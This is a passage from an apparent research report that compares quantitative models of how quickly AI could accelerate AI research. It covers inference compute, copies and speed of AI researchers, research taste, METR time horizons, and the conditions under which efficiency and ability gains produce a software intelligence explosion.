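Research taste has a much stronger effect. The equations include inference compute for writing code but not for choosing experiments. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, or about 1.5 times for each standard deviation. If AI's taste improved by three standard deviations in a year and AI made all the research decisions, progress would speed up about 3.5-fold, more than it would with a hundred times as much inference compute. Real research judgement can take a lot of compute, since an agent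 may have to read dozens of papers and reason at length about each result, so the model probably understates how much inference matters once AI directs the research.

Another simplification is that the model has no separate variable for serial speed, so a laboratory would incur the same parallelisation penalty whether it bought faster copies or more copies. The model also divides chips between training, experiments and coding in fixed proportions instead of following the allocation rule, and one of the developers suspected that a chip would not be equally valuable in each use.

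The fastest takeoffs in the simulations usually come from taste alone. Better taste makes AI improve faster, which improves its taste further. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling takes less time than the last. This happened in 38% of simulations with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the developers. Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year. Lifland raised this to 30% after considering factors outside the model. One was that a laboratory with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

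### What changed in the 2026 updates

AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts repeatedly this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a new way to date the same milestone, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. It extrapolates the speed-up minus one, so going from 1.5 times to 2 times counts as a doubling, from 0.5 to 1.

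This method accounts for inference costs indirectly, because a speed-up measured in a working laboratory already reflects what its agents cost, how long people wait for them and how many its chips can run. But if a chip shortage began next year, the extrapolation would not reflect it until the measured speed-up slowed.

The largest change came in November, after METR investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. That is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and its probability was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their August model.

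All of the update's contributors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
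| Trend in how much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

Only the first method uses the full set of equations for inference and experiments. Selecting simulations that match the new data is a reasonable shortcut, but if the equations are wrong, the selected runs may have reached the right speed for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

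A 1.7-fold acceleration requires a much larger increase in labour. If labour and experiment compute contribute equally and substitute for each other with σ = 1, a laboratory with fixed experiment compute would need researchers who are 2.9 times as fast. With λ at 0.6, it would need 5.9 times as many researchers working at the original speed. An increase on that scale is plausible for Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. This conclusion assumes a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

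If more labour caused the speed-up, the need to run experiments has not yet cancelled out the benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strongest versions of the compute-bottleneck objection, but not a bottleneck that begins somewhat later, which Davidson always found more plausible. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that experiment compute probably drove part of the acceleration, which would make the data weaker evidence of what AI labour can achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli also notes that the METR report covers only AI research, and that progress in other fields may depend on data that a laboratory can't generate internally.

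A variant of the November model shows how much its forecast date depends on AI's ability. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates the skill of predicting which small experiments will work at scale from the harder skill of choosing measures that reflect real value. If AI improves at both by three standard deviations a year, at the 2025 pace of progress, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027. If the harder skill improves by only half a standard deviation a year, that AI arrives in February 2029. Computing power grows at the same rate in both cases.

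### Changing Forethought's starting point

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) begins when AI can fully automate AI research. It notes that this could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI, which would add little labour, or with a million far better ones. To be specific, it adopts the scenario from Forethought's 2024 interviews, with 30 equally capable copies for each researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

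Forethought uses several methods to estimate how much this would speed up software progress. The one that is easiest to adapt gives labour and experiment compute equal weight and sets λ to 0.6:

speed-up = copies^0.3 × speed^0.5

With 30 copies at 30 times human speed, this gives 2.8 × 5.5, or about 15. The other methods include surveys and the slow-company thought experiment. Most of the numerical estimates fall between 5 and 28. Forethought settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

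The next table shows the speed-up the formula gives for smaller and slower workforces. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so with compute fixed, matching three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress. The last column shows how long that would take if the initial pace stayed constant.

| Copies per researcher | Speed of each copy | Speed-up of software progress | Time for three years of AI progress |
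|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 times human | 15 | 5 months |
| 3 | 30 times human | 7.6 | 9 months |
| 1 | 30 times human | 5.5 | 13 months |
| 30 | 3 times human | 4.8 | 15 months |
| 30 | Human | 2.8 | 26 months |
| 3 | 3 times human | 2.4 | 30 months |
| 1 | Human | 1 | 6 years |

Running a tenth as many copies halves the pace, while running them at a tenth of the speed cuts it by more than two-thirds. A single fast copy for each researcher is worth more than 30 copies at three times human speed. In the simulation, halving the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion take twice as long.

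A laboratory could probably run the workforce that Forethought assumes, with 30 AI copies for each of 1,000 researchers and each copy working 30 times faster than a person. In the three-hour version of the worked example, 17 tokens per second matches a person, so each copy would write 510 tokens per second and the whole workforce about 15 million. That is about a sixth of what OpenAI's whole fleet could have produced with long contexts at the end of 2025. The true share would be larger, because running copies that fast reduces the chips' total output. If OpenAI's computing power quadruples in 2026, as it did in 2025, the share falls to about a twenty-fifth before adjusting for that lost output.

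After the start, the supply of AI labour is hardly a constraint. Forethought assumes that labour is proportional to the level of software, which doubles when improvements are as useful as having twice as many copies. It holds compute fixed but sets σ to 1, so extra labour can always speed up research. Progress accelerates if software doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The median estimate is 1.2 doublings, just above that threshold, and the number falls towards zero as software approaches its limits.

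With these inputs, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happens within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress does. In one illustration, six years of progress increases the number of AI copies from 30,000 to 30 million, raises their speed from 30 to 120 times human speed, and makes each copy much more capable.

Forethought also tested a version in which AI's contribution starts as a 10% boost and grows gradually over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one barely changed, at 59%, and the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32%. The gradual version also assumed more favourable returns to research and a more distant limit on software, so the rise isn't evidence that a slow start leads to a faster explosion.

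### Two earlier models

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE cover more of the economy in less detail. Both estimate the training compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with the brain, and divide software and hardware research into many tasks that AI gradually automates. The AI Futures Project explains that the share of tasks automated, the compute available to automate them and the compute for experiments together determine how much research gets done. A laboratory with very little inference compute could therefore train an AI capable of doing research but get little research done with it.

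*GATE* (2025) models economic growth with training and inference competing for the same chips. Training expands the range of work AI can do, and inference does that work. Investment in chips responds to the returns, but adjustment costs limit how quickly the economy can add more. The model is better suited to studying how fast AI spreads through the economy than to studying one laboratory over a few months.

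The dates from Davidson's model and GATE have depended heavily on their inputs. Davidson's original settings gave human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating those settings for faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The project puts GATE's median at 2034.

### Few, slow and expensive

Critics of fast takeoff argue that, because the price of running frontier models tends to rise, the first AI able to do a researcher's job may need so many chips that a laboratory can run only a few copies. Each copy may also take so long to reason that it works no faster than a person. In Forethought's formula, one such copy for each researcher would not speed up research at all.

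None of the three main forecasts includes this phase. Forethought's forecast starts after it by definition, with 900 times the labour. AI 2027 has 300,000 copies of a superhuman coder in the quarter that coder appears. The AI Futures Model includes efficiency in its definition of an Automated Coder, so if a very expensive system could do the work in 2031 and a cheap one in 2035, the milestone would fall in 2035. This definition is legitimate, but a reader who treats the first demonstration of the ability as the milestone will expect takeoff too soon.

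The usual reply is that the expensive phase will be short, and the price trends suggest that a fall from $1,000 an hour to $50 would take one to three years. Ability also depends on the model, not only on how much is spent on each task. On METR's software tasks, GPT-4o levelled off at those that take people about ten minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 could manage some that take people more than two hours.

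Still, one to three years is comparable to the length of the takeoffs in these forecasts. When the AI Futures Model came out, Lifland's median time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Waiting that long for the automated workforce to become affordable could double the time to superintelligence.

The length of the phase depends largely on how fast the first copies work. Suppose a laboratory starts with one copy per researcher and can multiply the number of copies by 15 each year, the rate estimated earlier for a fixed level of ability. If the copies work at human speed and never get faster, the laboratory needs about 1,000 per researcher to reach Forethought's median speed-up of 8, and it reaches that number in 2.6 years. If they work at ten times human speed, it needs 22 per researcher, which takes 14 months. Progress by the first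 copies would shorten both delays.

The critics therefore have a stronger case about cost than about speed. Even in its standard mode, GPT-5.6 Sol is already faster than a person on the worked example. The first AI researcher would be as slow as a person only if it used a much larger model, or far more tokens per task, than today's agents do. A small, expensive but fast workforce seems more plausible, and by Forethought's formula it would still speed up research considerably.

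AI's performance so far in 2026 also weakens the case for a long delay. OpenAI and Anthropic already use agents on a large scale at costs they are willing to pay. Cotra (2026) concludes from the METR report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But these agents assist researchers instead of replacing them, so the price of the first full replacement remains unknown. Naam (2026) makes a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that forecasts overstate AI's ability. The tasks AI completes at an 80% success rate in the AI 2027 scenario are more than 100 times as long as those it completes at that rate inside OpenAI and Google.

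### The forecasts compared

The last column below applies the test of cutting inference compute to a tenth while leaving everything else unchanged.

| Forecast | Copies and speed | Share of chips | What increases the supply of AI labour | Effect of a tenth of the inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 300,000 at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, 600,000 at 430 in late 2027 | 6% of the leading company's | More chips, a custom inference chip and smaller models | Fewer or slower copies, but no equation connects them to research progress |
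| AI Futures Model | No separate figures; both are part of coding labour | A fixed share for coding | More chips, and greater efficiency as AI improves | Research 12% to 49% slower once AI does all the coding |
| November 2026 trend extrapolations | None | None | Continuation of trends in taste, productivity or automation | None, unless the trend itself changes |
| Forethought's explosion model | 30 per researcher at 30 times human speed | Not stated; compute is fixed | Better software | Initial pace halved with fewer copies, or cut by 68% with slower ones |
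| Davidson's 2023 model | Depends on compute and the tasks AI can do | Separate amounts for automation and experiments | More chips, better hardware and better software | Less research on the tasks AI has automated |
| GATE | Depends on inference compute | Chosen within the model, between training and inference | Investment, better hardware and better software | Less automated work across the economy |

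## Comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of ability

AI progress can speed up through efficiency, when the same chips run more AI researchers, or through ability, when AI can do more of the research. Tadepalli works out how fast each has to improve for AI progress to keep accelerating without new chips or staff, then estimates both rates from recent data. Ability seems to be growing more than fast enough, while the growth of efficiency is very close to the required rate.

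### Dividing research into tasks

The standard equation for research progress combines all research effort into one number. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into many tasks instead. As before, ability (Tadepalli's "capability") is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is research output per unit of inference compute. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61.

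Let α be the share of tasks AI can do, L the human staff, and X the AI labour that the chips supply, measured in researchers. If the laboratory assigns people and chips to tasks as well as it can, its research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds until AI can do so many tasks that each automated task gets less labour than each task left to people. People then move back to some of the automated tasks, and output is L + X. The table below applies the model with σ = 0.61 and sets the output of the human staff alone to 1.

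| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

Better efficiency gives a laboratory more AI labour, which corresponds to moving down a column of the table. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output only 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the other half. Better ability lets AI do more of the tasks, which corresponds to moving along a row. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, output never exceeds 11 times its starting level, because automating more tasks spreads the same AI labour over more work.

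### The condition for an explosion

In the model, efficiency and ability both improve with the level of AI technology, A:

- share of tasks left to people = A^(−μ)
- output per unit of inference compute = c × A^η

In the earlier equation for research progress, λ is the parallelisation exponent and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Combining it with these two formulas gives

- efficiency return = λη / β
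- ability return = λμ / [(1 − σ)β]

The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The ability return is the number of times the ceiling in the bottom row of the table doubles for the same increase in effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, because a return below 1 eventually slows progress, however high the other is.

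The lower return, r, also determines how quickly progress accelerates in the long run. Each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate of technology by 2^(r − 1). If r is 2, the growth rate doubles each time, but if r is 1.07, it rises by only 5%. A laboratory could therefore meet the condition for an explosion and still see its progress accelerate very gradually.

### Estimating the efficiency return

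If research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates it as

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both rates are in natural logarithms, so AI becomes e^0.92, or about 2.5, times as efficient each year, while research effort grows 2.4-fold. The figure for research effort is the growth in staff at leading laboratories since late 2022.

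The figure for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in open models' prices at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues put this fall at 3.2-fold a year. The other three estimates each get a sixth of the weight and measure savings in training, not inference. They cover language models, image classifiers, and the improvements to language models that help equally at every scale.

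These estimates differ so much that the choice between them can determine the result. The next table shows the return recalculated for several of them, including the fastest and slowest annual rates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The last column uses a growth rate of 1.15 for research effort, which includes experiment compute as well as staff.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Gain per year | Return, counting staff only | Return, counting experiments too |
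|---|---|---|---|
| All algorithmic progress, fastest estimate | 10-fold | 2.68 | 2.00 |
| Open-model prices, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Initial training at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Efficiency easily passes the test if it grows 10-fold a year and clearly fails if it grows 1.5-fold. At Tadepalli's own average, it fails once experiments are counted. The model otherwise leaves out the compute used for experiments, although a shortage of it could stop an explosion by itself.

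A laboratory's efficiency gains also draw on ideas from the rest of the field, where research and engineering staff grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 in logarithms. Dividing 0.92 by 0.21 instead would give a much higher return of 4.4. The periods don't match either, because most of the staff growth came after 2022, while the three training estimates mainly cover the decade before.

The open-model prices are the most relevant of the four estimates because only they concern the cost of running a model. But they come from a few models answering science questions, since Gundlach and colleagues had too few open models to estimate a trend for software tasks. Open models also trail the best models by a few months to a year, so their prices may not match a leading laboratory's costs.

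Those prices may also have fallen partly because developers used more chips for training, either to train small models for longer or to distil larger ones. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the inference compute needed for a given result to about a tenth. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing its training compute in this way. If a third of the measured gain in open models came from extra training, the return based on their prices alone would fall from 1.36 to 0.91.

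### Estimating the ability return from time horizons

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research on models into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates ability from METR's time horizons.

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their successful attempts to estimate how long each task takes a person. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In its Time Horizon 1.1 release, METR (2026) found that the best models' horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023.

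To convert horizons into a share of research, we need to know how working hours divide among short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that, for tasks longer than four hours, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), and estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the work still left to people. If people still had to do 40% of the work today, they would have to do 16% after one doubling and 6% after two.

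Only part of this growth would continue on fixed chips, because some of it came from using more compute for training. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to better software. The ability return is then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 1.93 is the yearly growth of the horizon in logarithms and 0.39 is 1 − σ. Tadepalli's more precise figure is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The table shows what happens to the return when one input at a time varies across Tadepalli's range.

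| Input | Baseline | Range | Ability return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 2.3 to 5.3 |
| k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 1.4 to 4.9 |
| σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 1.3 to 7.9 |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 4.6 to 2.6 |

No single input lowers the return below 1, but setting both k and σ to their lowest values lowers it to about 0.5.

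The estimate of k is especially weak because it depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52. METR also chose its tasks to test models, not to represent how AI researchers spend their time, and real projects can take months. If such projects make up much of the work, k should be lower. At Tadepalli's other baseline values, the ability return falls below 1 if k is under 0.38, that is, if doubling the horizon automates less than 23% of the remaining work.

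The horizons are uncertain for the longest tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

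METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier work. But the ability return depends on how fast the horizon grows, not how long it is, so it would be the same if real research were always ten times as hard for AI as METR's tasks. The estimated return would be too high only if ability improves more slowly on messy research than on tidy tasks, which is plausible for skills such as choosing a project.

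The calculation also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. In practice, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed on another third. AI may therefore remain unable to do some short tasks even as its horizon grows. If such tasks made up 5% of research, output could never exceed about 2,200 times the human level with σ at 0.61, or 20 times with σ at 0.

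### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli simulated the uncertainty by drawing 200,000 combinations of the six inputs from their ranges.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the ability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulated cases that explode, not the chance that AI progress will explode. Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and the figure depends on how much weight each source gets. In 56% of the original simulation's draws, the efficiency return exceeds 1. A rough recalculation gives about 74% if open-model prices get all the weight, and about 42% if the four sources get equal weight. Keeping the original weights but setting the growth of research effort at 1.15, to include experiments, gives about 29%.

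The simulation also almost never draws a value for efficiency growth near the slowest source's estimate of 0.09. That estimate lowers the average, but most draws fall between 0.42 and 2.02. The simulation doesn't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

The efficiency return is lower than the ability return in 80% of draws. This result is somewhat more robust, because the growth of research effort affects both returns equally and so can't change which is lower. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

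### Chips, speed and quality

A return below 1 would mean that AI progress could not accelerate through software alone, with chips and staff held fixed. But by the earlier estimate, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If efficiency also rises 2.5-fold, the supply of AI labour grows more than 11-fold, and progress could accelerate for years.

The model also doesn't measure serial speed separately, so one copy that works ten times as fast counts the same as ten copies. This probably makes the efficiency return too low, because the estimate compares efficiency with past growth in the number of researchers, who duplicated some of one another's work, and a faster copy adds no duplication. If all efficiency gains made copies faster instead of more numerous, the return would be 1.07 / λ, or 1.9 with λ at 0.55. Actual gains make copies both faster and more numerous.

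Efficiency in Tadepalli's sense also includes better work on tasks that AI can already do. A new AI model that writes better code at the same cost is more efficient, although most people would call it more capable. So even if efficiency is the bottleneck in Tadepalli's model, the price of tokens may not be. A laboratory could overcome the bottleneck with AI that chooses experiments better than any person. The estimate of 0.92 would miss most of that improvement, because it measures the falling cost of reaching a fixed score. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which produces the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model.

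In this model, people always do some of the tasks, however good AI becomes. If AI did all of them, human-only tasks would no longer impose a ceiling, and only the efficiency condition would remain of the two. Forethought's analysis of a software explosion starts from full automation.

Assuming constant returns is a further simplification. Cunningham and colleagues explain how AI could cause a "growth spurt" that later stalls. Growth could stall because some improvements have a ceiling, such as the limit on faster kernels described earlier. It could also stall because there are costs that AI can't reduce. For example, if the cost of running a model has two equal parts and AI can reduce only one, the total can't fall by more than half.

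### Plentiful agents with limited reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, make nearly the opposite assumption about what is scarce. They compare improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. Robots pick the low apples cheaply but can't reach the high ones, however many robots there are. If agents can reach a share h of the improvements, the share nobody has found yet is

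h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each dollar finds improvements. A laboratory should pay for agents first, and switch to people when its spending on agents reaches

(1 / r_A) × ln[h(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h) r_H)]

The table gives an illustration in which $1 million of human work would find 63% of the improvements.

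| Share agents can reach | Agents' speed per dollar compared with people | Amount worth spending on agents | Share of improvements agents find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 times | $135,000 | 22% |
| 30% | 100 times | $37,000 | 29% |
| 60% | 10 times | $260,000 | 56% |

Making agents ten times cheaper raises their contribution by 7 percentage points, while doubling their reach raises it by 33 points. When agents are cheaper, the laboratory should spend less on them, because they exhaust the improvements within their reach sooner.

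The model predicts that each new generation of AI brings a burst of improvements, and then progress stalls. Cunningham and Shetty give the example of an agent that tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training about 11% faster. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-optimised program as much as a person could in a week to a month. But running the agent again would not add the same amount.

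In this model, agents can sustain their own improvement only if there are enough undiscovered improvements just beyond their current abilities. Each doubling of their time horizon must produce more than one doubling in the next generation. This condition does not depend on the price of running the agents.

The two models disagree less than they seem to, because the main limit on research today can differ from the limit that is easing more slowly. By the earlier counts, OpenAI's chips could supply perhaps 100 times as much labour as its research staff. If AI could do half of research tasks, Tadepalli's formula would put the laboratory at 5.5 in the first table. Ten times as much AI labour would raise that only to 5.8, while AI that could do 90% of tasks would raise it to 68. With 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, a 1% increase in AI labour adds less than a 1% increase in human labour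 would, until AI can do about 86% of the tasks.

Ability seems to be the tighter limit for today's agents. In the tests described earlier, they left budgets unspent or repeated nearly identical experiments. But if AI can do half the tasks now, and software keeps improving ability and efficiency at Tadepalli's baseline rates, extra AI labour would become more valuable than extra human labour after about a year and a half, and efficiency would then be the tighter limit.

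### How much each gain in ability adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues combine efficiency and ability in one feedback loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and ask how much research effort each extra point adds. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research effort) × (extra research effort per point) × (points gained per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

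They set the first factor to 1 and the last to 6.5, where a unit of progress is a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm of efficiency. Each point must then add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so upgrading to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The best available data suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the gain per point may have risen recently. If the whole gain came from the last eight points, each would have added about 17%, enough to pass the threshold.

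As in Tadepalli's model, the result depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they become ten times as efficient, the threshold falls to about 7%, so the observed 9% is enough. If they become 1.5 times as efficient, it rises to about 42%. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

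Cunningham and colleagues also relate the condition to the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes to running its AI researchers. They estimate from older studies that one extra index point is worth roughly 16% to 35% more copies of these researchers. If the laboratory divides its budget well, the gain in research effort is 0.15 to 0.3 times that share, so the share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold.

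By the earlier rough estimate, OpenAI spends about 4% of its research compute on running agents. At that share, an extra point adds only about 1% to research effort, far less than the 9% implied by the estimates of Anthropic's staff. The older studies may no longer apply, or the staff may greatly overestimate their gains. Or laboratories may spend much less on AI researchers than would be worthwhile, in which case they could speed up research by giving agents more of the chips they already have.
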